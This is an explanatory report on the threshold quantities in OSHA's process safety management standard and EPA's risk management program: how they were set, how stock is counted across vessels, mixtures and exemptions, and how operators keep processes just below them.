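# Threshold quantities in chemical safety rules and the hazards left at small, unregulated sites

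## The two American rules and what a threshold quantity triggers

Two federal rules set out what American companies must do to prevent large fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces the process safety management standard (PSM). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the risk management program (RMP). Each rule lists chemicals and sets a weight for each one, called a threshold quantity. An operator who holds at least that weight in one process takes on a long series of duties, none of which apply just below it. Ammonia is as toxic at 9,900 pounds as at 10,000, so what happens at sites just below the threshold matters. Holding less may have made these sites safer, or it may only have taken them out of the regulator's view, and the chemical they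 no longer keep may now be somewhere else.

### Where the rules came from

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then inspected American producers and users of the same chemical and found that its existing standards offered little protection against a sudden large release. They dealt mainly with the amounts of a substance that workers breathe or touch on an ordinary day. OSHA described this gap in the notice that issued its PSM rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992).

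In August 1985 a plant in Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime and methyl chloride and injured 135 people. OSHA then ran a trial program of special inspections in the chemical industry. It concluded that detailed equipment specifications would not make chemical plants safe and might keep the technology from improving, which explains much about the later rule. Inspectors needed to look at how a company managed its hazards as well as at its pipes and tanks.

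Accidents continued while OSHA worked on its rule. In 1988, an ammonium perchlorate explosion at the PEPCON plant in Henderson, Nevada, killed two people and injured 350. In October 1989, an accident at the Phillips 66 chemical complex near Houston killed 24 people according to the 1992 notice, or 23 according to OSHA's later booklet for employers, *Process Safety Management* (2000).

OSHA proposed its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in July 1990. Four months later, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required OSHA to issue the standard and listed its minimum contents. The law also required EPA to write a companion rule to protect the public outside the plant, and it provided for the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. The CSB cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations, as the Congressional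 Research Service's *EPA’s Role in Emergency Planning and Notification at Chemical Facilities* explains.

OSHA issued the final standard in February 1992. Congress had asked for EPA's rule by November 1993, but EPA published its list of chemicals and threshold quantities in January 1994 and the duties in June 1996, according to the history in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The first sites had until June 1999 to comply.

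The two rules differ in whom they protect. PSM defines a catastrophic release as one that seriously endangers employees in the workplace. RMP covers public health and the environment, and defines the public as everyone except the site's own employees and contractors. Some states run their own OSHA-approved programs and enforce standards at least as effective as the federal ones. Thirteen state and local agencies have taken over RMP enforcement from EPA in all or part of their territory.

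### What the weight is measured in

A threshold quantity is the weight of a listed chemical in one process at which a rule begins to apply. PSM lists more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals by name, with thresholds that include 100 pounds for phosphine, a fumigant gas, 2,500 pounds for methyl bromide, and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. It also covers flammable gases and many flammable liquids as classes, with a threshold of 10,000 pounds. RMP's thresholds range from 500 to 20,000 pounds.

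Both rules count the amount of a chemical in each process. The current text of PSM, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, defines a process as any use, storage, manufacturing, handling or on-site movement of a listed chemical, so storage alone counts. Connected vessels form a single process, as do separate vessels close enough together for one release to involve them. RMP has almost the same definition. A covered process is one that holds enough of a listed chemical for PSM or RMP to apply.

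A site's total stock is therefore not enough to determine whether the rules apply. Two 6,000-pound ammonia tanks count as one covered process if a pipe joins them, but as two uncovered processes if they are unconnected and far enough apart.

PSM applies at or above its threshold quantity, while RMP, in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, applies only to a process that exceeds its threshold. The rules also list different chemicals and set different threshold weights, which matters more. EPA has confirmed, for instance, that a site can hold enough chlorine for PSM but too little for RMP. PSM also exempts retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and normally unoccupied remote installations, regardless of how much they hold.

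### What coverage requires

The central duty under PSM is the process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong. Before it starts, the employer must compile written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, including the maximum amount of chemical the process is meant to hold. A team then examines the process using a recognized method, which can be as simple as a what-if checklist. At least one team member must be an employee with experience of that process. The team has to consider earlier near-disasters, the consequences if controls fail, the plant's location and possible human errors. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and document how, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

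Other duties keep the plant in the condition that the analysis assumed:

- Written operating procedures must cover startup, normal running and emergency shutdown, and the employer certifies every year that they are still accurate.
- The employer must inspect and test tanks, piping, relief valves, alarms and pumps, record the results, and correct any equipment outside its safe limits.
- Under "management of change", the employer must work out the technical basis and the safety effects of an alteration before making it. A like-for-like replacement part is exempt.
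- At least every three years the employer must audit its own compliance.

Further requirements cover training, contractors, welding permits, checks before startup, accident investigation and emergency planning. Most of this is ordinary good practice at a large refinery, but it can be much more than the owner of a cold store with one refrigeration system would otherwise have written down.

RMP repeats much of this and adds duties concerning the surrounding community. The operator must analyze a worst-case release, meaning the failure of a vessel or pipe that would carry dangerous toxic concentrations, heat or blast pressure the farthest. The operator must also compile a five-year accident history, coordinate with local emergency services, file a risk management plan with EPA, and update the plan at least every five years. PSM requires no such filing, and OSHA does not require employers to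 register their covered processes.

EPA's paperwork estimates suggest that the burden of crossing the threshold varies greatly from one kind of site to another, and presumably so does the temptation to stay below it. In *Risk Management Program Requirements and Petitions to Modify the List*, a 2025 request to renew its data collection, the agency assumed that a newly covered large manufacturer would spend 32 hours learning the rule, 33 preparing and submitting the plan and 188 documenting its prevention program. For a small or medium-sized business outside manufacturing, it assumed 12, 8.25 and 7 hours, or a little over three working days in total. The estimates exclude new equipment, and where PSM also applies, EPA attributes most of the prevention work to OSHA's rule.

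### All or nothing under PSM

A process barely over the threshold is subject to all of PSM. OSHA's inspectors work from a question-and-answer directive which says that an employer with a covered process must comply with every provision. The directive took effect in January 2024, and Alaska's labor department reissued it as Keith (2024), *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard*. Showing that a large release is unlikely does not exempt a process, because coverage depends only on the quantity in it.

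One of the directive's examples is a warehouse that stores hair spray, shaving cream and similar products in aerosol cans. The flammable propellant in the cans sometimes totals more than 10,000 pounds and sometimes less. The warehouse is not a covered process below that amount, but if the propellant reaches 10,000 pounds at any point, every element of PSM must be in place, even though the building already meets the fire code for aerosols. An employer who wants to stay out of PSM by limiting stock must be ready to show that the process always holds less than the threshold quantity.

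On paper, that puts the burden of proof on the employer, but in practice the employer has to offer proof only if somebody asks. Covered employers do not register with OSHA and uncovered ones have no reason to contact it, so the agency has no filing that would show an inspector which warehouses hold 9,500 pounds.

A site below the threshold quantity may still be subject to other OSHA standards, such as the one on flammable liquids, and to two general duty clauses, which have no threshold quantity. The clause in the Clean Air Act requires anyone who runs a site with extremely hazardous substances to prevent accidental releases and limit their consequences. Under the clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must protect their workers from serious recognized hazards.

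Under the text of RMP, the rule's threshold quantities do not limit the Clean Air Act clause. But neither that clause nor OSHA's requires a scheduled hazard analysis or a plan on file. Before 1992, OSHA relied on its clause for chemical hazards and had to support each citation with industry codes and consensus standards. That experience was part of the case for writing PSM. How far the clauses reach small sites in practice depends on enforcement, which is discussed later.

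### Three levels under RMP

EPA's RMP rule is more graduated than PSM. EPA (1996) divided covered processes into three groups according to the harm a worst-case release could do off-site, the accident record, and whether PSM already applied.

Program 1 is for processes that pose little danger to the neighbors. To qualify, the process must have had no release in the past five years that killed or injured anyone off the site or required an environmental cleanup there. The worst-case release must also not reach the nearest place where the public might be, such as a house, school, office or park. The operator analyzes that release, reports the accident history, coordinates with local responders and files a plan, but does not have to run a prevention program.

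Program 3 covers processes that fail the Program 1 test and either fall under PSM or belong to one of ten industry categories, such as petroleum refining. Its prevention requirements are nearly identical to PSM's, so an operator covered by both rules does most of the work only once. Program 2 covers the remaining processes. EPA intended it largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses, and its prevention program is shorter. The operator must still review hazards, write procedures, investigate accidents and audit compliance, but does not need a formal system for managing change, a pre-startup review or welding permits.

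So RMP adjusts its requirements to a site's surroundings, which PSM does not. The same tank of chlorine can fall into Program 1 in open country and into a higher program beside a school. But a tank that holds slightly less than the threshold quantity falls into no program, even if the school is next door. RMP therefore has the same sharp cutoff as PSM, though the increase in requirements is smaller for some of the sites that cross it.

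Most of the political argument over RMP has been about the duties that apply above the threshold quantity. EPA added requirements in 2017, withdrew most of the new prevention duties in 2019, and added more requirements in 2024, including outside audits after some accidents and studies of safer technology at some plants. In February 2026 it proposed to rescind or cut back much of the 2024 package, which would save an estimated $235 million to $242 million a year. The proposal would not change the general duty clause.

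### Which sites are in the program

About 11,500 sites are subject to RMP, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (updated March 2026). They include refineries, chemical manufacturers, farm suppliers, drinking-water and wastewater plants, food and beverage producers, and chemical warehouses. Many of the food businesses are covered because they use ammonia for refrigeration.

Of the 5,238 existing sites that EPA expected to refile their plans between 2025 and 2027, it classed 2,988, or 57 percent, as small or medium-sized businesses outside manufacturing. Large manufacturers made up 20 percent. This matters for thresholds because a farm supplier or a town waterworks may have more room than a refinery to change how much it stores, and fewer engineers to run a safety program if it remains covered.

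EPA originally expected the program to cover far more sites. *Chemical Accidental Release and Prevention*, an Idaho state page from the program's early years, gives the agency's estimate as roughly 66,000, many of them small users of propane, chlorine or ammonia. At least some of the 55,000 difference comes from a change in the law rather than from operators slipping under a threshold. In 1999 Congress exempted flammable fuels that a site burns itself or sells at retail, which removed a great many propane tanks from the program.

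The number also changes from week to week as sites enter and leave the program. An operator that is no longer subject to RMP must notify EPA within six months, a step known as deregistration. These notices are some of the best evidence on sites that drop below a threshold quantity. They don't cover sites that have always stayed just under the threshold, because the operators of those sites never filed a plan that they could withdraw.

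## How the thresholds were set and how a site's quantity is counted

To determine whether PSM or RMP applies, an operator compares the weight of the chemical in the process with its threshold quantity. Both numbers are less exact than they look. OSHA and EPA took their thresholds from simplified models and rankings, then rounded them. The weight depends on counting rules about pipes, walls, mixtures and parked trucks, which can put a process above or below the threshold without changing the hazard.

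### OSHA's list and quantities

OSHA compiled its list of toxic and reactive chemicals, Appendix A of PSM, from nine existing lists and guides. They included laws in New Jersey and Delaware, the European Community's directive on major accident hazards, EPA's list of extremely hazardous substances for emergency planning, and a hazard guide from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Every chemical in Appendix A was on at least one of the nine, and most were on several. The sources often gave different quantities for the same chemical, so OSHA had to work out its own.

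For toxic chemicals it used a Gaussian dispersion model, a standard way of estimating how a gas thins out as the wind carries it. For a steady release at ground level, the textbook version gives the concentration straight downwind as

C = Q / (π × u × S × H)

where Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and S and H measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upward at a given distance. If C is the concentration that endangers people and the distance is fixed, the formula gives the release rate that would just reach that concentration. Multiplying by the length of the release gives a weight. The weight rises in direct proportion to the concentration people can tolerate, which is why the most poisonous gases have the smallest thresholds.

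OSHA assumed a wind of 4.3 meters per second (about 10 miles an hour), average mixing over a built-up area, and a release lasting one hour. It also assumed that all the chemical turns to gas at ground level, that the gas is as dense as air, and that nothing on the site holds it back. Delaware had made the same assumptions.

Only some of the model's assumptions are cautious. Many liquids would evaporate too slowly to become a cloud within an hour, so the model overstates their reach. But chlorine is much heavier than air and tends to stay near the ground, and the model assumes ordinary weather. For the worst-case analysis that RMP requires of covered sites, EPA specifies a wind of only 1.5 meters per second and very stable air. In the formula, the lower wind speed alone almost triples the concentration. An amount just under OSHA's threshold is therefore not safe, and a release on a calm night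 could be dangerous at a distance where the model shows no danger.

OSHA then rounded its results, mostly upward, so its thresholds for toxic chemicals are generally the same as Delaware's or somewhat higher. It did this to simplify the rule, and noted that its other standards cover smaller amounts of toxic material. The lowest threshold it set was 100 pounds.

Several thresholds changed between the 1990 proposal and the final rule. The threshold for anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water) rose from 5,000 to 10,000 pounds, and OSHA's only explanation was that the new figure better reflected the hazard. The threshold for propargyl bromide fell from 7,500 pounds to 100 once OSHA classed it by its toxicity instead of its reactivity. Organization Resources Counselors, a consulting group whose recommendations had helped shape the rule, proposed its own formula, which gave a threshold of 450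 pounds for arsine, a very poisonous gas, compared with OSHA's 100. OSHA called the group's approach interesting but kept its own. A plant with 300 pounds of arsine would have exceeded OSHA's threshold but not the group's, though both methods were defensible.

For reactive chemicals, OSHA started from the NFPA guide, which rates how readily a substance explodes or decomposes. OSHA chose the substances with the two highest ratings, 3 and 4. The threshold is the amount whose explosion would produce a pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch above normal at 100 meters, roughly the pressure at which serious damage to buildings begins.

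The 10,000-pound threshold for flammable liquids and gases came from the American Petroleum Institute's safety guide, which applied to sites that could suddenly release more than five tons of gas or vapor. The institute had found that vapor clouds sometimes exploded after releases as small as one ton, but that most explosions followed releases of more than five tons. OSHA kept the five-ton figure but applied it to a site's whole stock, including the part that would never evaporate. The institute objected that only a small part of a crude oil spill turns to vapor at once, so 10,000 pounds of crude is far less dangerous than 10,000 pounds of lighter hydrocarbons. OSHA answered that fires kill workers too, and that a test based on "credible" or "worst-case" releases would require too much judgment.

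OSHA also considered exempting small businesses. Most commenters on the point said the danger depends on the amount of chemical, not the size of the company, and OSHA agreed.

### EPA's ranking

EPA recounted in 2014 that Congress had required it to list at least 100 substances, including 16 that Congress chose itself. In compiling the list, EPA had to consider how badly a release could hurt people, how likely a release was and how many people it might reach. In setting each threshold, it had to consider the substance's toxicity, reactivity, volatility, dispersibility, combustibility and flammability.

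For the list rule of January 1994, EPA looked mainly for chemicals that can kill or seriously injure after a short exposure and that evaporate readily enough to form a cloud. A liquid counted as volatile enough if its vapor pressure, a measure of how strongly it tends to evaporate, was at least 10 millimeters of mercury. EPA then scored each toxic chemical by dividing the airborne concentration considered dangerous by a factor for how easily the chemical becomes airborne. Gases received the highest factor, while a liquid's factor depended on its molecular weight and boiling point. A low score meant that a chemical was both poisonous and quick to spread. EPA sorted the scores into bands and assigned each band a threshold, from 500 pounds for the lowest scores to 20,000 pounds for the highest.

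This method ranks chemicals without calculating the effect of a given weight at a given distance. It can support setting a lower threshold for chlorine than for ammonia, but it cannot show that 2,500 pounds is the right threshold for chlorine. The bands are also wide enough that chemicals with rather different scores share a threshold.

EPA listed individual flammable gases and very volatile flammable liquids, those with a flashpoint below 73°F and a boiling point below 100°F, and gave them all a threshold of 10,000 pounds. (The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite.) PSM covers many more substances because it includes any liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F, whatever its boiling point. Toluene, a common solvent, can count toward PSM's threshold but is not on EPA's list.

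Toxicity data have improved since the early 1990s. In 2014 EPA asked for comment on raising some thresholds, lowering others, and recalculating them from newer estimates of how much of a chemical people can safely breathe in an emergency.

### What the lists leave out

Both agencies mostly judged each chemical on its own. That approach misses much of the reactive hazard, because many explosions start when incompatible substances mix or when a substance that is stable in storage gets too hot. For reactivity, OSHA listed only chemicals that can explode or decompose violently by themselves. Appendix A lists two mixtures of the fumigant chloropicrin, one with methyl bromide and one with methyl chloride, but it has no entries for combinations of substances that react with each other.

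Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024) reproduces in full OSHA's question-and-answer directive for inspectors, which describes an explosion at a company that was blending water-reactive chemicals. The company did not intend any reaction, but a leaking line let water into the blender, and the explosion killed several people. An employer already subject to OSHA's Process Safety Management (PSM) standard must compile information on what could happen if materials mix by accident, but the possibility of such an accident does not bring a process under PSM. A process is covered only if it involves a sufficient quantity of a listed or flammable chemical.

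As an exception to its thresholds, PSM applies to the manufacture of explosives and fireworks in any amount. It does not apply to storing or using finished explosives unless they qualify under another heading.

EPA's list covered reactivity less than OSHA's did, although the statute mentioned it. The 1994 version included high explosives, but EPA removed them in 1998. In 2014 EPA asked whether it should add explosives, reactive substances and ammonium nitrate. Ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, is on neither agency's list.

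The lists are also hard to change. OSHA had proposed a formula that would bring new toxic chemicals under PSM automatically, but it needed emergency exposure values that the American Industrial Hygiene Association had published for only a few substances. Commenters objected, and OSHA dropped the formula, so each addition to Appendix A now requires a rulemaking. Even small corrections may not reach the rule's text. In 1992 OSHA announced that it was deleting "liquid" from the sulfur dioxide entry, because the gas is just as harmful, but the word still appears in the eCFR's August 2026 version.

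### The two sets of thresholds

The table compares five common entries in PSM and in the RMP regulation.

| Chemical | PSM: at or above | RMP: above |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1,500 lb | 2,500 lb |
| Ammonia, anhydrous | 10,000 lb | 10,000 lb |
| Ammonia in water | 15,000 lb, if more than 44% ammonia | 20,000 lb, if 20% ammonia or more |
| Hydrofluoric acid | 1,000 lb, anhydrous only | 1,000 lb, if 50% or more |
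| Flammable liquids | 10,000 lb, any with a flashpoint below 100°F | 10,000 lb, named liquids only |

The concentration cutoffs matter much more than the difference between "at or above" and "above", which affects only a site with exactly the threshold quantity, such as 10,000 pounds of ammonia. A large enough tank of 30 percent ammonia solution can fall under RMP, but no quantity of it falls under PSM. The same is true of 70 percent hydrofluoric acid, which industry commonly buys.

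Each rule is stricter than the other for some chemicals. PSM has the lower threshold for chlorine and covers more flammable liquids, while RMP covers weaker solutions of ammonia and hydrofluoric acid.

### The amount at one moment

OSHA counts the amount of a chemical in a process at any one time, not the amount used over a year. A plant that receives 1,000 pounds of chlorine every week and uses it up before the next delivery goes through 52,000 pounds a year without reaching the PSM threshold of 1,500 pounds. Having 1,600 pounds in the process for even one afternoon would reach it.

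A tank's quantity is the most it actually contains at any one time, not its capacity. A tank that could hold 12,000 pounds of ammonia is below the threshold if it never contains more than 9,000. This is a sensible way to measure the worst possible release, because chemical a plant has already used cannot escape. It also means that coverage depends on the delivery schedule as well as the equipment.

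Employers count each toxic chemical separately. They add flammable gases together and flammable liquids together but, under the directive, do not combine the two totals. A process with 9,000 pounds of flammable gas, 9,000 pounds of flammable liquid and 1,400 pounds of chlorine is below all three thresholds, so PSM does not apply to it. The whole standard applies to a process with 10,000 pounds of flammable gas alone.

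When a chemical falls under two headings, the lower threshold applies. Methyl chloride has a threshold of 15,000 pounds in Appendix A, but it is also a flammable gas, so PSM applies at 10,000 pounds.

### Connected and nearby vessels

Aggregation means adding together the contents of several vessels before comparing the total with the threshold quantity. OSHA's 1990 proposal used the plural "processes", and companies asked whether they would have to add up everything on the site. A few commenters wanted this, but most did not. OSHA agreed with the majority that small amounts scattered around a plant are less likely to escape all at once than the same weight in one place. The final rule therefore applies the threshold to each process separately, and the definition of a process determines which vessels are counted together.

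Vessels joined by a pipe always count as one process, even if the pipe has a closed valve or a pair of closed valves with an open vent between them. Underground pipes and temporary hoses count as connections too. In the directive's example, a small process draws flammable liquid from a larger one through a narrow pipe. Fire walls and distance separate the two, and neither is likely to set off a release in the other, but the pipe still makes them one process. OSHA's reason is that valves and procedures can fail, and PSM exists partly to make sure that companies maintain them, so a company cannot use those valves to escape the standard.

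Unconnected vessels count together if they are close enough for one release to involve them all. OSHA has no standard distance or formula for this, so the employer has to judge, considering the chemical, the amounts and the layout of the site. Passive safeguards such as distance, dikes and blast walls can support a finding that two vessels are separate, but sprinklers and automatic shutoffs cannot, because they have to work at the right moment.

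Two examples in the directive differ only in the chemical. In each, two unconnected pressurized tanks hold 8,000 pounds apiece and are so close that their containment dikes share a wall. If the tanks hold propane, a leak from one will probably catch fire or explode and damage the other, so OSHA adds them together, and the total of 16,000 pounds exceeds the 10,000-pound threshold. If they hold ammonia, OSHA sees no reasonable way for a leak from one tank to cause a leak from the other, so it counts them as two separate processes of 8,000 pounds each, and PSM applies to neither.

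The ammonia answer makes sense if only one tank fails, but less sense if a single event, such as a runaway truck, hits both, and the site's neighbors do live next to 16,000 pounds of ammonia. OSHA does allow for a common cause when the chemical is in a building that could burn down. In another example, a warehouse holds 24 80-pound cylinders of hydrogen fluoride on two racks at least 120 feet apart. Because a fire could engulf the whole open building, OSHA treats the racks as one process with 1,920 pounds, which is above the 1,000-pound threshold.

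Each of those racks holds 960 pounds. A fire-rated wall between them, built up to the ceiling, could make them separate processes, as long as the few cylinders in use elsewhere in the building did not bring either side to 1,000 pounds. The wall would make a fire on one side less likely to release everything. But all 1,920 pounds would still be in the building, and PSM would no longer apply to any of it.

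In the aerosol warehouse mentioned earlier, by contrast, all the cans stored near one another form one process because a fire in one could spread to the rest. Each can holds up to 33 ounces, and none could cause a disaster alone. To count the flammable gas, the operator gets the weight of propellant per can from the safety data sheet or the manufacturer and multiplies it by the number of cans. At a quarter of a pound per can, the warehouse would reach 10,000 pounds with 40,000 cans.

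### The edge of the site

For flammable liquids and gases, PSM also requires that the 10,000 pounds be "on site in one location". OSHA lost a case against Motiva Enterprises in 2006 because it had never explained this phrase. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals against OSHA's citations, threw them out because it could not tell whether the activities in question were on site and in one location. It left OSHA to define the phrase officially.

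OSHA (2007) interpreted the phrase "on site in one location" in *Interpretation of OSHA's Standard for Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*. The phrase refers to contiguous areas controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers, and the ordinary rules about connected and nearby vessels apply within those areas. "Contiguous" can mean nearby as well as touching, so a road through the middle of a plant would not necessarily divide it. OSHA admitted that the phrase, read this way, overlaps heavily with the definition of a process, but argued that some redundancy was unavoidable.

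The phrase still excludes chemicals beyond the employer's boundary. If a process reaches its threshold only when the employer counts a pipeline or truck outside the fence, PSM does not apply. OSHA interpreted the rule for toxic chemicals as having the same limit, although the phrase appears only in the clause on flammables. It also wanted PSM's boundaries to match those of RMP, which applies to a "stationary source", meaning buildings and equipment in the same industrial group, on contiguous properties and under common control.

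Ownership therefore affects the count. In one of the directive's examples, a company makes hydrogen and pipes it to an affiliated company on the same property. Their combined stock exceeds the threshold, so PSM applies to the whole system and both companies may be responsible for it. If two unrelated companies had tanks of the same size on either side of a fence, the 2007 definition would give no basis for adding their quantities together.

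### Mixtures and solutions

Many sites hold a listed chemical mixed with something else. Under OSHA's one percent test, which dates in its current form from a July 2016 memorandum, a toxic or reactive chemical counts toward the threshold if it makes up at least one percent of the mixture. Only the chemical's own weight goes into the total. Where Appendix A specifies a minimum concentration, that figure replaces the one percent.

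OSHA's main example is chloropicrin, which has a threshold of 500 pounds. A process contains 2,000 pounds of a mixture that is half chloropicrin by weight:

2,000 lb × 50% = 1,000 lb of chloropicrin

That is twice the threshold, so PSM applies. With 900 pounds of the same mixture, the process would hold 450 pounds of chloropicrin and PSM would not apply. If a mixture is just under one percent chloropicrin, the chloropicrin does not count, even if a very large tank contains more than 500 pounds of it.

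A second part of the test excludes chemicals that would hardly evaporate. The employer may leave out any part of the process where the chemical's partial pressure, its share of the pressure of the vapor above the liquid, is below 10 millimeters of mercury, but must document the finding. In the directive's example, 11,000 pounds of a 3 percent solution contains 330 pounds of a chemical whose threshold is 100 pounds. PSM does not apply because the chemical makes up less than 0.9 percent of the vapor, which gives a partial pressure of less than about 7 millimeters (0.009 × 760). In the chloropicrin example, this step is omitted and the mixture is assumed to give off enough vapor.

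RMP uses the same two cutoffs, one percent and 10 millimeters, for most toxic mixtures.

Flammable mixtures work differently under PSM. If the mixture as a whole meets the definition of a flammable liquid or gas, its entire weight counts, including the parts that do not burn. In OSHA's example, 8,000 pounds of flammable liquid are mixed with 2,000 pounds of a fine solid that cannot burn. The mixture weighs 10,000 pounds, so PSM applies, although it would not apply to the liquid alone.

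OSHA's answers are not always consistent. Under one answer in the directive, employers count the whole weight of a formaldehyde solution of 37 percent or more, while under the general test they count only the chemical. An employer with 1,500 pounds of a 50 percent solution would therefore have 1,500 pounds by the first method, which is above a 1,000-pound threshold, and 750 pounds by the second, which is below it.

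Appendix A lists several chemicals only in their anhydrous (water-free) form, so PSM does not cover ordinary hydrochloric acid in water, however much a site has. OSHA treats hydrogen fluoride the same way, although one of the chemical's entries in the list does not contain the word "anhydrous". Ammonia is the exception, with its own entry for solutions stronger than 44 percent. The threshold for those solutions is higher than for anhydrous ammonia because, as OSHA explained, water makes ammonia less flammable and less harmful. PSM can also cover a solution that is not on the list. Dimethylamine in water, for example, may count as a flammable liquid.

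### Exemptions and the reasons for them

Some stocks do not count toward a threshold, however large they are. The most important exemption for industry covers flammable liquids in atmospheric storage tanks, which operate at or very close to ordinary air pressure. PSM leaves these liquids out if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. An older OSHA standard already governed them, and OSHA thought they had less potential for catastrophe. A liquid below its boiling point mostly spills as a pool, whereas propane under pressure turns to gas as soon as it escapes.

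The exemption applies to tank farms and stacks of 55-gallon drums, even when the tanks are piped to a process that PSM covers. But it applies only to storage and transfer. If a company puts an agitator in a tank and uses it to blend a product, the tank's entire contents count toward the threshold. Pressurizing the tank with nitrogen to 8 to 10 pounds per square inch also ends the exemption, because the tank is then no longer atmospheric.

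The exemption for workplace fuel covers hydrocarbons that a site burns itself, such as propane for heating or gasoline for its vehicles. OSHA considered these uses uncomplicated and less likely to cause a catastrophe, and other standards already covered them. The American Petroleum Institute pointed out that without the exemption the rule would reach an enormous number of small businesses only because they had a fuel tank. The fuel loses its exemption if it is part of a process with another covered chemical. A pottery can burn any amount of propane in its kilns without coming under the rule, but if an aluminum plant also feeds chlorine into its furnaces from a stock above the chlorine threshold, the rule covers its propane too. Hydrogen for forklift trucks is not exempt, because hydrogen is not a hydrocarbon. In RMP, the 1999 act of Congress mentioned earlier provides a similar exemption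 and also exempts fuel held for retail sale.

Farms are outside PSM because OSHA's regulations for agriculture adopt only a few of its general industry standards. These include a standard on storing and handling ammonia, but not PSM. A farmer can therefore keep more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia for fertilizer without being subject to PSM, although a refrigeration system for storing fruit after harvest may be covered. RMP exempts ammonia that a farmer holds as a crop nutrient, as the Clean Air Act expressly allows.

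OSHA exempted retail facilities because it believed they keep chemicals in small packages and containers, which makes a large release unlikely. It gave gas stations as an example, and few commenters objected. PSM does not define "retail", and OSHA's attempts to define it led to a long dispute, discussed later. Under the current policy, OSHA does not issue PSM citations to wholesalers of farm supplies, grain and some other farm products. Many farm suppliers keep ammonia in large tanks, so the policy seems inconsistent with OSHA's original reason for the exemption.

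PSM also exempts remote installations where nobody normally works, since a release there is unlikely to hurt employees. The directive applies this exemption to a water plant with one-ton chlorine cylinders. Workers spend an hour and a half on an average day at the plant, which is four miles from its main facility. The test concerns other parts of the employer's operation and the people who work there. RMP has no such exemption. PSM also exempts oil and gas drilling because OSHA planned a separate standard for it.

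Two other industries are legally subject to PSM, but OSHA does not routinely enforce it against them. Since 2000 OSHA has not enforced the standard at oil and gas production sites, pending a study of whether they can afford to comply. Since 2003 it has enforced the standard at distilleries only after a death or catastrophe involving alcohol.

### Similar hazards on opposite sides of the line

A one-ton cylinder of chlorine holds 2,000 pounds, which is more than PSM's threshold but less than RMP's threshold of 2,500 pounds. If a private company keeps a single cylinder at a staffed water plant, PSM applies but RMP does not. If a town runs the same plant with its own employees, in a state where federal OSHA enforces the law, PSM does not apply because federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government workers, so neither rule covers the plant.

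Deliveries can produce a similar result within one site. Suppose a plant's own equipment is too small to hold a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, but the plant draws the chemical from a tank truck that holds more than the threshold. While the truck's engine unit stays attached and the driver attends the unloading, the Department of Transportation has jurisdiction and OSHA does not count the truck's contents. If the driver unhooks the trailer and leaves it there to feed the process, the contents count and PSM applies to the trailer and everything connected to it. This distinction has some logic because another agency's rules govern the attended truck, but those rules cover unloading and do not require the plant to analyze the hazards of its own process.

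Coverage varies most for anhydrous ammonia. Both PSM and RMP apply to a tank holding 12,000 pounds at a cold store. At a farm supply wholesaler, RMP applies to the same tank, but OSHA does not enforce PSM. On a farm that uses the ammonia as fertilizer, neither rule applies.

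## How operators keep a process below the threshold

An operator whose process holds slightly more than a threshold quantity can either comply with PSM or RMP or reduce the quantity. Neither rule forbids reducing it to avoid coverage, and OSHA's guidance recommends doing so. How much safer the site becomes depends on the method. A water plant that switches from chlorine gas to bleach eliminates its chlorine containers, whereas building a fire wall between two storage racks leaves the same amount of chemical in the building.

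### Smaller stocks and more deliveries

The simplest method is to order less at a time. If R is the stock left when the truck arrives, D is the size of a delivery and U is a year's use, then

highest stock = R + D

deliveries per year = U / D

A plant might use 60,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia a year and have 2,000 pounds left whenever a delivery arrives. If it takes four deliveries of 15,000 pounds a year, its stock peaks at 17,000 pounds, which is over the 10,000-pound threshold in both rules. If it takes eight deliveries of 7,500 pounds instead, its stock peaks at 9,500 pounds and neither rule applies.

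The hazard at this plant has shrunk. The largest possible release is 44 percent smaller, and the average stock has fallen from 9,500 pounds to 5,750. But the tank, pipes and valves are unchanged, and someone now connects a delivery hose twice as often. The extra deliveries also put more ammonia trucks on the road, which a later section covers.

An appendix to OSHA's PSM standard, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, advised smaller businesses that might lack the resources for a full program on how to bring their stock "below the established threshold quantities". They could order smaller shipments and keep only the minimum they needed to run efficiently and safely. OSHA said a smaller inventory would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

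### The 1994 letter on a half-empty tank

An operator may keep a small stock in a tank that could hold far more. In February 1994 Chris Kuiper, the president of a Colorado company called Environmental Health and Safety, asked OSHA whether the threshold applied to the amount a system contained or the amount it could contain. His example was an ammonia tank that could store 20,000 pounds, in which the operator kept only 5,000. The attached distribution system could hold another 2,000.

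OSHA (1994) replied to Kuiper on June 1 that PSM does not apply to a tank with room for a threshold quantity if the operator never puts that much in it. The employer must, however, have an effective control program and be ready to show OSHA that the process stays below the threshold at all times. Kuiper had also asked what form the proof should take, and OSHA left that to the employer, though it expected to see documents on both current and past operations. The inspectors' directive of 2024, in the copy that the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development issued, still cites the Kuiper letter on this point.

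This seems inconsistent with OSHA's refusal to treat connected tanks as separate when the separation depends on a valve or procedure that might fail. A limit on how full to keep a tank is also a procedure that might fail. One mistaken delivery that filled Kuiper's tank would put it at twice the threshold, with none of PSM's safeguards in place. Perhaps OSHA treats the two cases differently because an inspector can check a stock limit afterward from gauge readings and invoices, but it did not give that reason in the letter.

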